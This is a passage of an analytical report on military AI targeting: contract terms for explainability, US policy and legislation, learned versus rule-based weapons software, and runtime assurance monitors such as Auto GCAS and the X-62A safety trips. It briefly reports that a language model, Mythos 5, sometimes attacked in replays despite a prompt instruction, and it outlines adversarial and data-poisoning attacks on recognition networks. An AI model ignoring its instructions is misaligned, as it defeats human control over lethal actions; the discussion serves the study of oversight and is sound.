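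The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies. The 2012 directive expressly stated that the urgent-need waiver did not apply to the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews when the services acquire or modify these weapons.

Learned models make it harder to say what counts as a modification. Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. An image recogniser might get new weights every month, and each change could look insubstantial even if a year of them produced a very different weapon. To address this, the reviewers could approve a range of permitted changes in advance, with tests that each new set of weights must pass.

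### From a policy to a contract

A requirement in a directive has no effect on a supplier until a procurement official turns it into contract terms. "The system shall be explainable" is almost useless as a term, because the two sides can disagree forever about whether the supplier has met it. For the image recogniser, a more useful set of terms would require the supplier to:

- log every input picture, score and label, with the version of the model that produced them;
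- keep each fielded version for ten years in a form that the buyer can run;
- submit to tests on pictures that the supplier has never seen, with a maximum error rate for each category;
- rerun any recorded incident within 72 hours, with changes that the investigators choose.

The numbers are invented, but a tester could check each of these terms. None of them requires a written rule.

The buyer also has to reward explainability when it compares bids. If it scores them only on detection rate and price, a company that spends money on logging and storage will tend to lose to one that doesn't. Officials also need test evidence, since otherwise they have to compare companies' promises.

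Access to the model is harder to negotiate. American defence contracts have traditionally based the government's rights in software on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use, change and share the software. If a company developed it with private money, the government gets much narrower rights, and for a commercial product it usually accepts terms close to those of its ordinary licence. The traditional definition of software lists items such as source code and algorithms and treats databases separately. Its drafters did not have trained models in mind, so a cautious buyer names the weights and training data in the contract.

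Companies have developed large language models mostly with private money, so the government starts with the weakest rights to them. It most needs help with these models because they are the hardest systems to trace.

Suppliers have good reasons for secrecy. The weights are the product, and the training data may contain material that a company cannot legally pass on. An enemy who obtained the weights could also use them to design decoys. The government shares some of this interest in secrecy, and the White House memorandum directs agencies to help companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

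As a compromise, investigators could examine the weights on the supplier's premises, or a third party could hold a sealed copy and release it after a serious incident. A buyer who can only send inputs and read outputs can still measure error rates and do most kinds of replay, but cannot look inside the model or confirm independently which version is running.

One useful provision of the memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Investigators would then know when a model had changed. But the memorandum does not require anyone to keep the old version, which an inquiry into an incident like the Minab strike would need.

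Congress has also ordered physical and cyber security standards for military AI in the defence law for fiscal 2026, and these will become terms in all relevant contracts, according to Lawfare. The first progress report was due in mid-June 2026. After that date, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* argued that details settled inside the Pentagon would determine whether the law had any effect. The same law requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists its contents as performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. A supplier could apparently meet most of these requirements with a secure and accurate model that nobody can explain.

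### Faster approvals and proposed safeguards

Pentagon leaders have been trying to speed up approvals. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded adoption at "wartime speed", as ARI notes, and called for an "AI-first" force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Lawfare reports that Hegseth said that month that "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" were central to what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. An AI system can meet that standard without giving an investigator the reasons for a decision.

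Hegseth's orders on defence against drones go further. A September directive aimed to speed up counter-drone work, and a spokesperson for the responsible task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). An updated version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

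Drone incursions over American bases are a problem, and slow approvals can lead to deaths. But the order gives officials more reason to approve a system than to delay it. Someone who holds up a system because its error rate is unclear has to explain the delay, while Vincent's account mentions no matching record for someone who approves it too soon. Many of these weapons probably also qualify for the base-defense exemption, so the senior review would not catch a premature approval.

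A Senate committee has proposed stronger safeguards in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would write the directive's review process into law, require weapons to keep "records of target selection data and logic", and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so the committee evidently does not regard the safeguards as a reason to avoid either.

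If this becomes law, the definition of "logic" will matter a great deal. For a rule-based weapon, the log could list the conditions that each track met. For a neural network, it could hold the input, the score and the version of the weights, which are enough to replay the decision. If lawmakers require a readable chain of reasons, large networks will fail to meet the requirement. Reasoning systems would appear to meet it because they write down their reasons, but those reasons often leave out what caused the answer. Requiring enough data to replay the decision would be clearer and fairer to both kinds of software.

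The repository could be more valuable than the logs. Gettysburg's crew saw IFF failures for weeks before the shootdown, and tests had shown well before 2003 that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Neither warning led to action in time. Reporting near misses to an outside body would make such warnings harder to ignore.

ARI wants Congress to intervene earlier, by requiring AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon signs a contract. A model card would list gaps in the training data, conditions in which performance is expected to fall, failures found in testing and uses for which the system is not certified. Such a card could have prepared Maven's users for the trouble in Ukraine by disclosing that the system was trained mainly on pictures of Afghanistan.

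The timing is a weakness because many weapons contracts pay for development, so there may be no trained model to certify when the Pentagon awards them. Certifying the supplier's plans at that point and the model before fielding would make more sense. ARI also doesn't specify what a model must do to meet the explainability standard. If a good model card is enough, the standard tests auditability rather than explainability, and a large network can pass.

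None of these proposals had become law by late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include safeguards in the bill.

### Which software the rules favour

Military Standard 882E is the only American requirement here that clearly favours rule-based software, and it does so mainly where software can kill without anyone intervening. A supplier can avoid the top grade by having a person complete the command, provided that the system also has independent backups. Under Directive 3000.09, a rule-based weapon that targeted vehicles on its own would need the full senior review, while a learned model that proposed the same vehicles to an operator would not. Both requirements therefore tend to favour keeping a person in the process, whatever kind of software advises that person.

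They may have had a stronger effect because people misunderstood them. In 2021 an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required a human in every engagement decision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this "simply wrong". Lawfare reports that some leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. Horowitz tried to clear this up in 2023, telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop, although the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can engage targets without further intervention. Such misreadings may have discouraged some projects,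 but they would have discouraged rule-based autonomous weapons as well.

The legal part of premise 4 is therefore weaker than it looked. American policy requires testing, documentation, legal review and some ability to explain the technology. It does not require engineers to trace each decision to a written rule, and neither do NATO's principles or Article 36. An armed force may still want such traceability, but it must justify it on other grounds, such as safety or easier repair.

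Explainability requirements can have practical value. The Army could not establish how well Patriot had worked in 1991 because it lacked routine recordings, which a contract could have required. But documents help only if someone checks them and has the authority to refuse a weapon. The Senate bill would give much of that work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose funding would fall by two-thirds under the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year, according to the Arms Control Association.

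## The case for learned systems, and what militaries have bought

The law does not require weapons software to follow written rules, so armed forces that prefer such rules have to justify them by their results. Premise 5 was that the need to trace and repair decisions outweighs any performance gain from learned systems. Defenders of learned systems reply that the gain is large, and that written rules hardly work at all for some tasks.

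### Objects that nobody can list

In older American weapons that choose their own targets, software compares what the sensors pick up with a library of approved targets, and the weapon does not attack if nothing matches. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes this method in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

Matching works best where there is little behind the target, as in the air or at sea. On land the library grows quickly. For example, covering 20 types of vehicle from 36 directions and five heights, in ten states of cover from fully visible to half hidden under a net, would take 36,000 entries (20 × 36 × 5 × 10), before allowing for snow, shadow or damage. Software set to require a close match will miss most vehicles in a wood, but a looser setting will cause it to mistake tractors for targets and attack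 them.

A network trained on enough examples can recognise a view of a target that nobody listed, because it learns features that many views share, such as the line of a gun barrel. But when the input is something new, the network still produces a score for every label, sometimes a high score for a wrong one, while a strict library does nothing.

Work expects better recognition to reduce friendly fire. He cites an analysis of Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces to misidentification, mostly by human operators. That leaves much room for improvement, but it doesn't show that a learned model would do better. He also suggests that improved automation might have prevented USS Vincennes from shooting down an airliner. It might have, but Aegis had already measured the airliner's altitude correctly, so a clearer display could have helped without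 any machine learning.

### When jamming cuts the link

ARI considers jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video that its camera sends by radio. Near the target, the drone flies low, where hills can block the signal, and enemy jammers are close, so the pilot may lose the picture in the last few hundred metres.

Ukrainian engineers deal with this by adding a module for terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight. The speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes one kind as a camera and a chip that recognise objects and lock on to a target. Once the drone has locked on, its software can finish the attack without the radio link.

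Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A unit needs six or seven drones on average for each success at 15 percent, but only one or two at 75 percent, and the savings could easily pay for the module. The success rate does not show how often drones attacked the wrong vehicle, and better navigation also makes a drone more likely to reach a friendly truck if it has locked on to one.

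In most of these attacks a person still identifies the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI improved particular functions but did not make whole systems autonomous. This still seems broadly true. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that pilots fly the drones manually while neural networks recognise objects and steer the final approach. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

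Militaries can also counter jamming without learned targeting. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's journal, notes that both sides have flown drones on fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's signals without radio. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes this to modernised satellite equipment. Russian Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored map images, according to Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). American Tomahawk missiles used a similar method in 1991, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

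These methods bring a weapon to a known place or keep the pilot connected, but they do not help an unconnected drone follow a truck that drives off. Simple tracking software can follow a patch of contrast in the video, but it tends to lose the patch when the truck turns or passes behind a tree. Learned models are hardest to replace for following a moving target without a connection, which is a much narrower task than the claim "jamming makes AI necessary" suggests.

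### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Modern sensors produce more data than people can look through. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that time is the most compelling measure of AI's value in targeting. Correctly identifying a launcher is of little use if it has left by the time an analyst does so.

In the best-known comparison, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System in 2022 to do targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The corps's first experiment with Maven, in 2020, had not gone especially well. By early 2026, every American combatant command had Maven licences.

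The hundredfold saving is a rough comparison between two periods, because nobody ran the two teams side by side on the same problem. Not all of it comes from machine learning. Much of what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe is ordinary software work, such as combining data, sharing it and sending correctly formatted orders without retyping. When they considered extending such tools to ammunition supply and air sortie planning, they found that the main obstacle was getting access to data in units' own spreadsheets and slides. An army could get much of the benefit from better databases while leaving target identification to people or written rules.

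Speed can also weaken an army's protection against mistakes. If software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and ten analysts each spend 12 hours checking them, each target gets about seven minutes of one analyst's time. At 5,000 targets, each gets less than a minute and a half. The gain in speed is real only if the final checks were unnecessary or something else replaces them.

### Enemies can learn the rules too

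Another weakness of fixed rules is that an enemy can discover them. The invented rule for diving aircraft, for example, has a limit of 250 metres per second. An enemy who knows only that the limit lies between 100 and 420 metres per second can send diving decoys and see which ones draw fire. If each decoy tests the middle of the remaining range, five of them narrow it from 320 metres per second to 10. The enemy's missiles can then fly just below the limit.

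The argument is sound, but it also applies to learned models. The four-weight classifier correctly flagged a hostile aircraft flying at 5,000 metres, giving it a total of 3.33. If the pilot climbs to 7,000 metres, the total falls by 0.4 to 2.93, just under the threshold, and the classifier no longer flags the aircraft.

Nobody can do this sum by hand for a deep network, but an enemy with a copy of the network can use a computer to search for weak points. The enemy could get that copy from a captured drone, because an army that launches thousands of drones will lose some of them intact, with the model still on the chip. Small changes to a picture can add up. If a picture has 10,000 values (100 by 100 pixels) and a slight change to each moves the network's score by 0.0001, changing all of them in the right direction moves the score by 1. That may be enough to change the label, even though a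 person would see no difference. Doing this to a real tank is harder, because the enemy has to use paint or netting and the drone may approach from any angle.

Unlike a written threshold, a learned model is also vulnerable to data poisoning, a weakness that ARI lists. An enemy could, for instance, corrupt the training data by parking decoys where he expects drones to photograph them, in the hope that somebody will label them as real.

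Secrecy and frequent changes help protect both deterministic and learned software from enemy exploitation. A battery commander could vary a written speed limit from day to day and know roughly what each setting would let through, while every new version of a learned model needs new tests. The risk of exploitation is therefore a poor reason to prefer learned models.

### Reliability in place of reasons

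The strongest philosophical objection to premise 5 is that people are often right to rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years because of its results, before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Philosophers call the general view reliabilism. It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot describe that process. On this view, an army should care much more about how often a targeting system is wrong than about why.

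Demonstrating high reliability takes many trials. The 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests comes from multiplication. A system that fails once in 100 uses has just under a 5 percent chance of passing 299 trials in a row (0.99 to the power of 299). If one trial fails, the number needed to show the same reliability rises by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
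|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Suppose an army tests two programs on 30,000 friendly tracks. The rule-based program marks 30 of them as hostile, and the learned one marks none. In a war with 10,000 friendly tracks, the army should expect about ten mistakes from the rule-based program and probably fewer than one from the learned one. Anyone who prefers the rule-based program because it allows a better report after an incident has to justify ten times the risk to the pilots who would face it.

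Advocates of written rules can answer that the report would save lives. If engineers traced the first mistake and their repair prevented 90% of the rest, the expected total would fall from ten to about two. This argument is good where repairs work, but the Army knew of Patriot's misclassifications for years without fully correcting them. Even after a successful repair, the learned program in this example is still safer.

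### When the battlefield changes

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the war. Thirty thousand simulated flights that all derive from 50 recordings may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. Making the trials resemble the war is harder than making them independent, because the enemy's choices partly determine wartime conditions.

Suppose the learned program fails only when a certain kind of smoke is present, and then 2 percent of the time. If only 30 of the 30,000 tests include the smoke, the program has about a 55 percent chance of passing every test (0.98 to the 30th power). If the enemy notices that the smoke works and uses it in a tenth of engagements, the program will fail in one engagement in 500, which is 20 times the rate that the tests seemed to rule out. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but their result applied only to a battlefield with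 very little smoke.

Aspirin is a weak comparison because nobody alters the human body to make the drug fail. ARI gives the more relevant example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscapes look different.

Tests of rule-based software also go out of date, as tests of the Mark 6 exploder did near the magnetic equator. But someone who can read a rule can sometimes tell how a change in conditions will affect it. If the enemy begins using a slower missile, an engineer can see that the 250-metre limit will miss it. With a network, she has to collect new examples and test again, and the first examples may come from attacks that caused casualties.

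### Judgement about an opaque system

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that soldiers can use a system responsibly without fully understanding it. They call a system opaque in practice if people lack the skill or time to understand it, for example because its makers retrain it every few weeks, and opaque in principle if nobody could understand it. Large learned models are usually opaque in both ways.

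Wood and Rebera think a user needs a minimum knowledge of what the system does, good character and well-trained practical judgement. They hold that no set of rules can capture this judgement, which is a sense of what matters in a particular situation. If rules could capture it, engineers would probably already have built them into the system. A targeting program might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss a reason not to shoot him.

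A lieutenant may see from the smoke that today's battlefield differs from the one in the tests, which she could not learn from the table of trials. In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed man as a threat, but the person reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon and can stop the attack without knowing why the system was wrong.

This remedy works least well where learned systems are most attractive. No one can review the video from a drone with no radio link, and an analyst with 90 seconds per target may just accept the label. Wood and Rebera recognise that a person nominally in control may be unable to intervene, and they treat judgement as a limited resource. If judgement is limited, a system that proposes five times as many targets will use it up faster. Their argument justifies reliance on an opaque system by someone who knows its record, has time to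 think and can still reject its output.

### Weapons that armed forces held back

Armed forces have sometimes declined to use autonomy they already had. Critics of learned systems may cite these cases to argue for caution, but the weapons involved mostly followed written rules.

Britain's Brimstone missile, designed for use against columns of Soviet tanks, entered service in 2005 with a radar seeker that could search a set area for armoured vehicles by itself, comparing radar echoes with stored patterns. In Afghanistan, British rules of engagement generally required a person to identify the target, so the Royal Air Force bought a version with a second seeker that follows a laser spot, which a person keeps on the target. The change had a practical reason as well as the ethical one often given, because a radar pattern cannot distinguish an insurgent's pickup from a farmer's. Britain did not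 give up the original mode, and by most accounts Tornado crews fired a salvo of the radar-only missiles at Libyan armour in 2011.

The American LOCAAS was a small loitering weapon for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Work writes that the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A data link to an operator would have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and the enemy could have jammed it.

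The Navy did field CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Like LOCAAS, it chose its own targets without supervision. But it did not attack surface ships, no civilians travel at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Engineers could read the recognition software of both weapons, so the difference between them was the surroundings in which each would search.

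The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, or TASM, is a less clear case. People often cite it as a weapon that the US Navy gave up for fear of hitting the wrong ship, and its range and speed help explain the fear. It could fly about 250 nautical miles at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, so a full-range flight took about half an hour. In that time a ship at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction. If the missile found nothing at the expected position, it searched the area that the ship could have reached, in this case about 700 square nautical miles that might also contain merchant ships.

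Official doubts began earlier and were broader. In 1981, before the missile went into production, GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* found that the Navy was especially weak at identifying ships beyond the horizon, that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile, and that the threat was relatively low. In 2016, the U.S. Naval Institute attributed the missile's short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting distant ships, and noted that a fast ship could move a long way during the slow missile's flight.

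The Navy's priorities had also changed. In September 1992 it announced a shift from open-ocean war to operations near coasts, according to a GAO report on its aircraft. Fear of hitting the wrong ship was probably part of the reason for withdrawing the missile, but without a Soviet fleet to attack, it would have been vulnerable to cuts anyway. The withdrawal may also have been slower than the usual date of 1994 implies, because GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1995) still listed 593 of the missiles in the active inventory. The Navy later revived the idea, and Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk’s Chops* describes its work with the manufacturer, Raytheon, on a Tomahawk that could home in on the radar of a moving ship.

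### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The clearest recent sign of American preferences is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. His main lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", with buyers, engineers and users working closely together. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each of the services will set up its own component. *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (U.S. Southern Command, 2026) describes a separate, smaller body of the same name for Latin America and the Caribbean.

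The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability and 7 January as the deadline for nominating a commander, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon wants legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if none came. The Pentagon has also asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of an attempt to triple its spending on autonomous warfare, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

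This is weaker evidence for learned software than it looks. The memo's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange" (making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs). A cheap drone that follows written rules would also serve that purpose. Hegseth's impatience is easier to document. In Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*, he blames a risk-averse culture for slowing innovation. A buyer with that view will probably not wait for traceable software if an untraceable product is ready now.

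### Necessity, cost, doctrine and preference

An armed force may buy a learned system because nothing else can do the job, because it is cheaper, because its rules and strategy call for it, or because its leaders like the technology. Only the first two reasons are evidence about the software's performance.

| Choice | Necessity | Cost | Doctrine or preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone with a laser | Radar could not separate civilian from hostile vehicles | Minor | Rules of engagement required a person to identify the target |
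| LOCAAS not fielded | None | A data link would have added to it | Leaders feared unintended attacks |
| TASM withdrawn | The fleet could not reliably identify distant ships | Probably relevant after the Cold War | Strategy moved towards the coasts |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Strong near the target, where jamming cuts the link | Fewer drones for each success | Pilots usually still choose the target |
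| Maven Smart System | Strong for sorting images, weaker for the rest | Far fewer staff | Leaders want "wartime speed" |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not yet clear | Cheap weapons against expensive ones | Leaders want faster adoption and more risk-taking |

No armed force in these cases chose between a traceable program and a learned one that could do the same job. The closest comparison is a study in the Naval Engineers Journal that Crifasi summarises. It considered eight AI methods for targeting and dismissed two of them, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because they offered no way to justify their answers. Crifasi calls this "a legal showstopper", since commanders answer for whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. American procurement rules are not that strict, but an officer who has to sign off on a strike may be. The study also rejected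 naive Bayes, a much more readable method, because it wrongly treats an aircraft's speed, altitude and heading as unrelated.

The weapons that armed forces held back complicate the argument for fixed rules. Engineers could read LOCAAS's recognition software, but Pentagon leaders still worried about how far and for how long the weapon would search with no one able to stop it. They would presumably have had the same worry about a learned version.

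Premise 5 is most convincing where written rules perform nearly as well as a learned model, as they may in air defence. But an army that insists on traceable software gives up most of its capability against half-hidden vehicles.

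## Learned components inside fixed limits

An army that wants to hit half-hidden vehicles and still trace its mistakes can combine the two kinds of software. It can let a learned model propose actions and constrain it with written limits, or it can have AI write the rules and leave the AI out of the weapon.

### A monitor and a plan B

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is an example of runtime assurance. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to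 introduce the method.

Runtime assurance separates doing the job from staying safe. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, does the job, and much simpler software enforces the limits. The two repeat the same steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes an action, such as a turn.
2. A monitor predicts, from the measured position and speed, whether the system could still stay within its limits after that action.
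3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, a backup controller replaces or adjusts the action. Auto GCAS, for example, levels the wings and pulls up.

The monitor has to predict violations because a system can still be within its limits when it can no longer avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time. An attack drone can have the same problem near the edge of its permitted area. At 50 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, its turning circle has a radius of about 255 metres. If it flies straight at the boundary, it has to begin the backup turn slightly farther away than that, to allow for the time it takes to bank.

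The monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can check it once and keep it when they retrain the network. This would reduce the testing needed for each new set of weights. The monitor is also separate code, unlike an instruction in a language model's prompt. In the replays of the UK AI Security Institute's incident, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite such an instruction. A monitor that controlled the model's network connection could have blocked those attacks whatever the model wrote.

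Weapons designers used fixed limits long before computers, as in the anti-circular-run mechanisms of some torpedoes. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 now similarly requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the system, so it does not hold if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model. They also do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

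### One engagement with four limits

Suppose a battery defends an air base at night against slow attack drones. A learned model combines radar and camera data, labels each track and proposes targets. The launcher accepts a command to fire only from the monitor, which applies four limits that an officer has set:

- **Area:** the target is within 8 kilometres of the base and outside the corridor that friendly aircraft use.
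- **Time:** it is between 01:00 and 03:00, and the track data are less than two seconds old.
- **Target class:** the model gives "attack drone" a score of at least 0.90, and the radar measures a speed between 30 and 90 metres per second.
- **IFF:** three interrogations have brought no valid reply, and the battery's IFF equipment has passed a self-test in the last minute.

If a proposal breaks any limit, the launcher stays locked and the operator sees the track and the broken limit. At 01:40 the model proposes a track 5 kilometres away. The table shows what happens for six objects the model might have labelled "attack drone". All are within 8 kilometres, and only the last is in the corridor.

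| Real object | Speed (m/s) | Model's score | Valid IFF reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 50 | 0.96 | No | Battery fires, correctly |
| Friendly jet, dead transponder | 240 | 0.92 | No | Speed limit blocks a mistake |
| Friendly helicopter, working transponder | 60 | 0.93 | Yes | IFF limit blocks a mistake |
| Friendly helicopter, dead transponder | 60 | 0.93 | No | Battery fires on a friend |
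| Civilian light aircraft, off course | 55 | 0.91 | No | Battery fires on civilians |
| Attack drone in the friendly corridor | 50 | 0.97 | No | Area limit protects an enemy |

The monitor stops the second and third mistakes without any information about why the model made them. It cannot stop the fourth or fifth, because those aircraft satisfy every written condition. Raising the minimum score to 0.95 would save both aircraft, but the battery would also ignore any real drone that scored 0.93.

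The self-test would lock the launcher if the battery's own IFF equipment had stopped working, as USS Gettysburg's had, but it would not detect a fault in the helicopter's transponder.

An inquiry into the helicopter's loss could explain only part of the decision. The log would show that the monitor allowed the shot because the track met four conditions, and investigators could question the officer who set each one. But one condition was a score above 0.90, and to find out why the network gave the helicopter 0.93, investigators would again have to cover parts of the picture and test the network on new examples. The target-class limit also weakens the claim that engineers need to check the monitor only once, because retraining may change which objects score above 0.90 even if the monitor's code stays the same.

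The last row shows a problem with the fallback. An aircraft is nearly always safer after Auto GCAS pulls it up. An air-defence battery has no comparably safe fallback, because holding fire protects a friendly aircraft but lets an enemy drone hit the base. Runtime assurance suits attack better than defence, because when a weapon that hunts vehicles autonomously doesn't fire, the result is usually only a missed target.

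### What the X-62A flights measured

The best-known flight tests of learned pilots inside fixed limits used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight software. AI agents first flew it in December 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the agency's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

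According to The Air Current, the aircraft already had automatic "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet nears a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school did not change this system when it installed the AI. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said no test was riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

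The programme made 21 flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The last stage included mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The safety pilots never had to use their switch in the dogfights, according to Kohler's Air Force report, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

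This is good evidence that a test team can fly a learned pilot safely, which the programme manager told Defense One (2024) was the purpose. It is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because the trips are automatic and the pilots' record with the switch does not show how often one cut in. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop gives a count. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the dogfight results are classified.

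The limits closest to targeting seem to have had less protection than the limits on flying. DefenseScoop quotes a Pentagon statement that the team found ways to "train and test" the agents' compliance with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire "in advance of formal verification methods". In other words, the agents learned to respect these limits and testers checked that they usually did, which is weaker protection than a monitor that makes a violation impossible.

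Agents trained this way learn only what the developers think to reward. In early simulations the agents consistently beat human pilots, but nobody had included a rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the live flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, reports that pilots later found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. Engineers fixed this by adding a rule of thumb about closing speed to the training. The company also had fixed limits for ending a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of 1,000 feet.

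In September 2024 the same aircraft carried a monitor with a mathematical proof behind it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It continually simulates that turn from the jet's present position and finds the smallest margin, *h*, by which the jet would stay inside its limits. The backup's share of the control is

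λ = e^(−βh),

where β is a constant that sets how early the system intervenes. With β at 0.1, for example, the backup has 14 percent of the control at a margin of 20, 61 percent at a margin of 5 and all of it at zero. The pilot feels a gradual push instead of losing the aircraft all at once.

Pilots tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The jet stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it did not cross a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. It exceeded its 4g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. It also bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against the floor or ceiling. These faults are small, and the authors explain how to reduce them, but they show that a jet can slightly exceed a proved limit in flight.

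The pilot in these tests was human. The evidence for learned pilots under this type of monitor comes from less demanding settings. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, flew neural-network controllers on small drones, with runtime assurance enforcing limits on position and speed. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in charge of a simulated X-62 and had the monitor steer the X-62 away from another aircraft.

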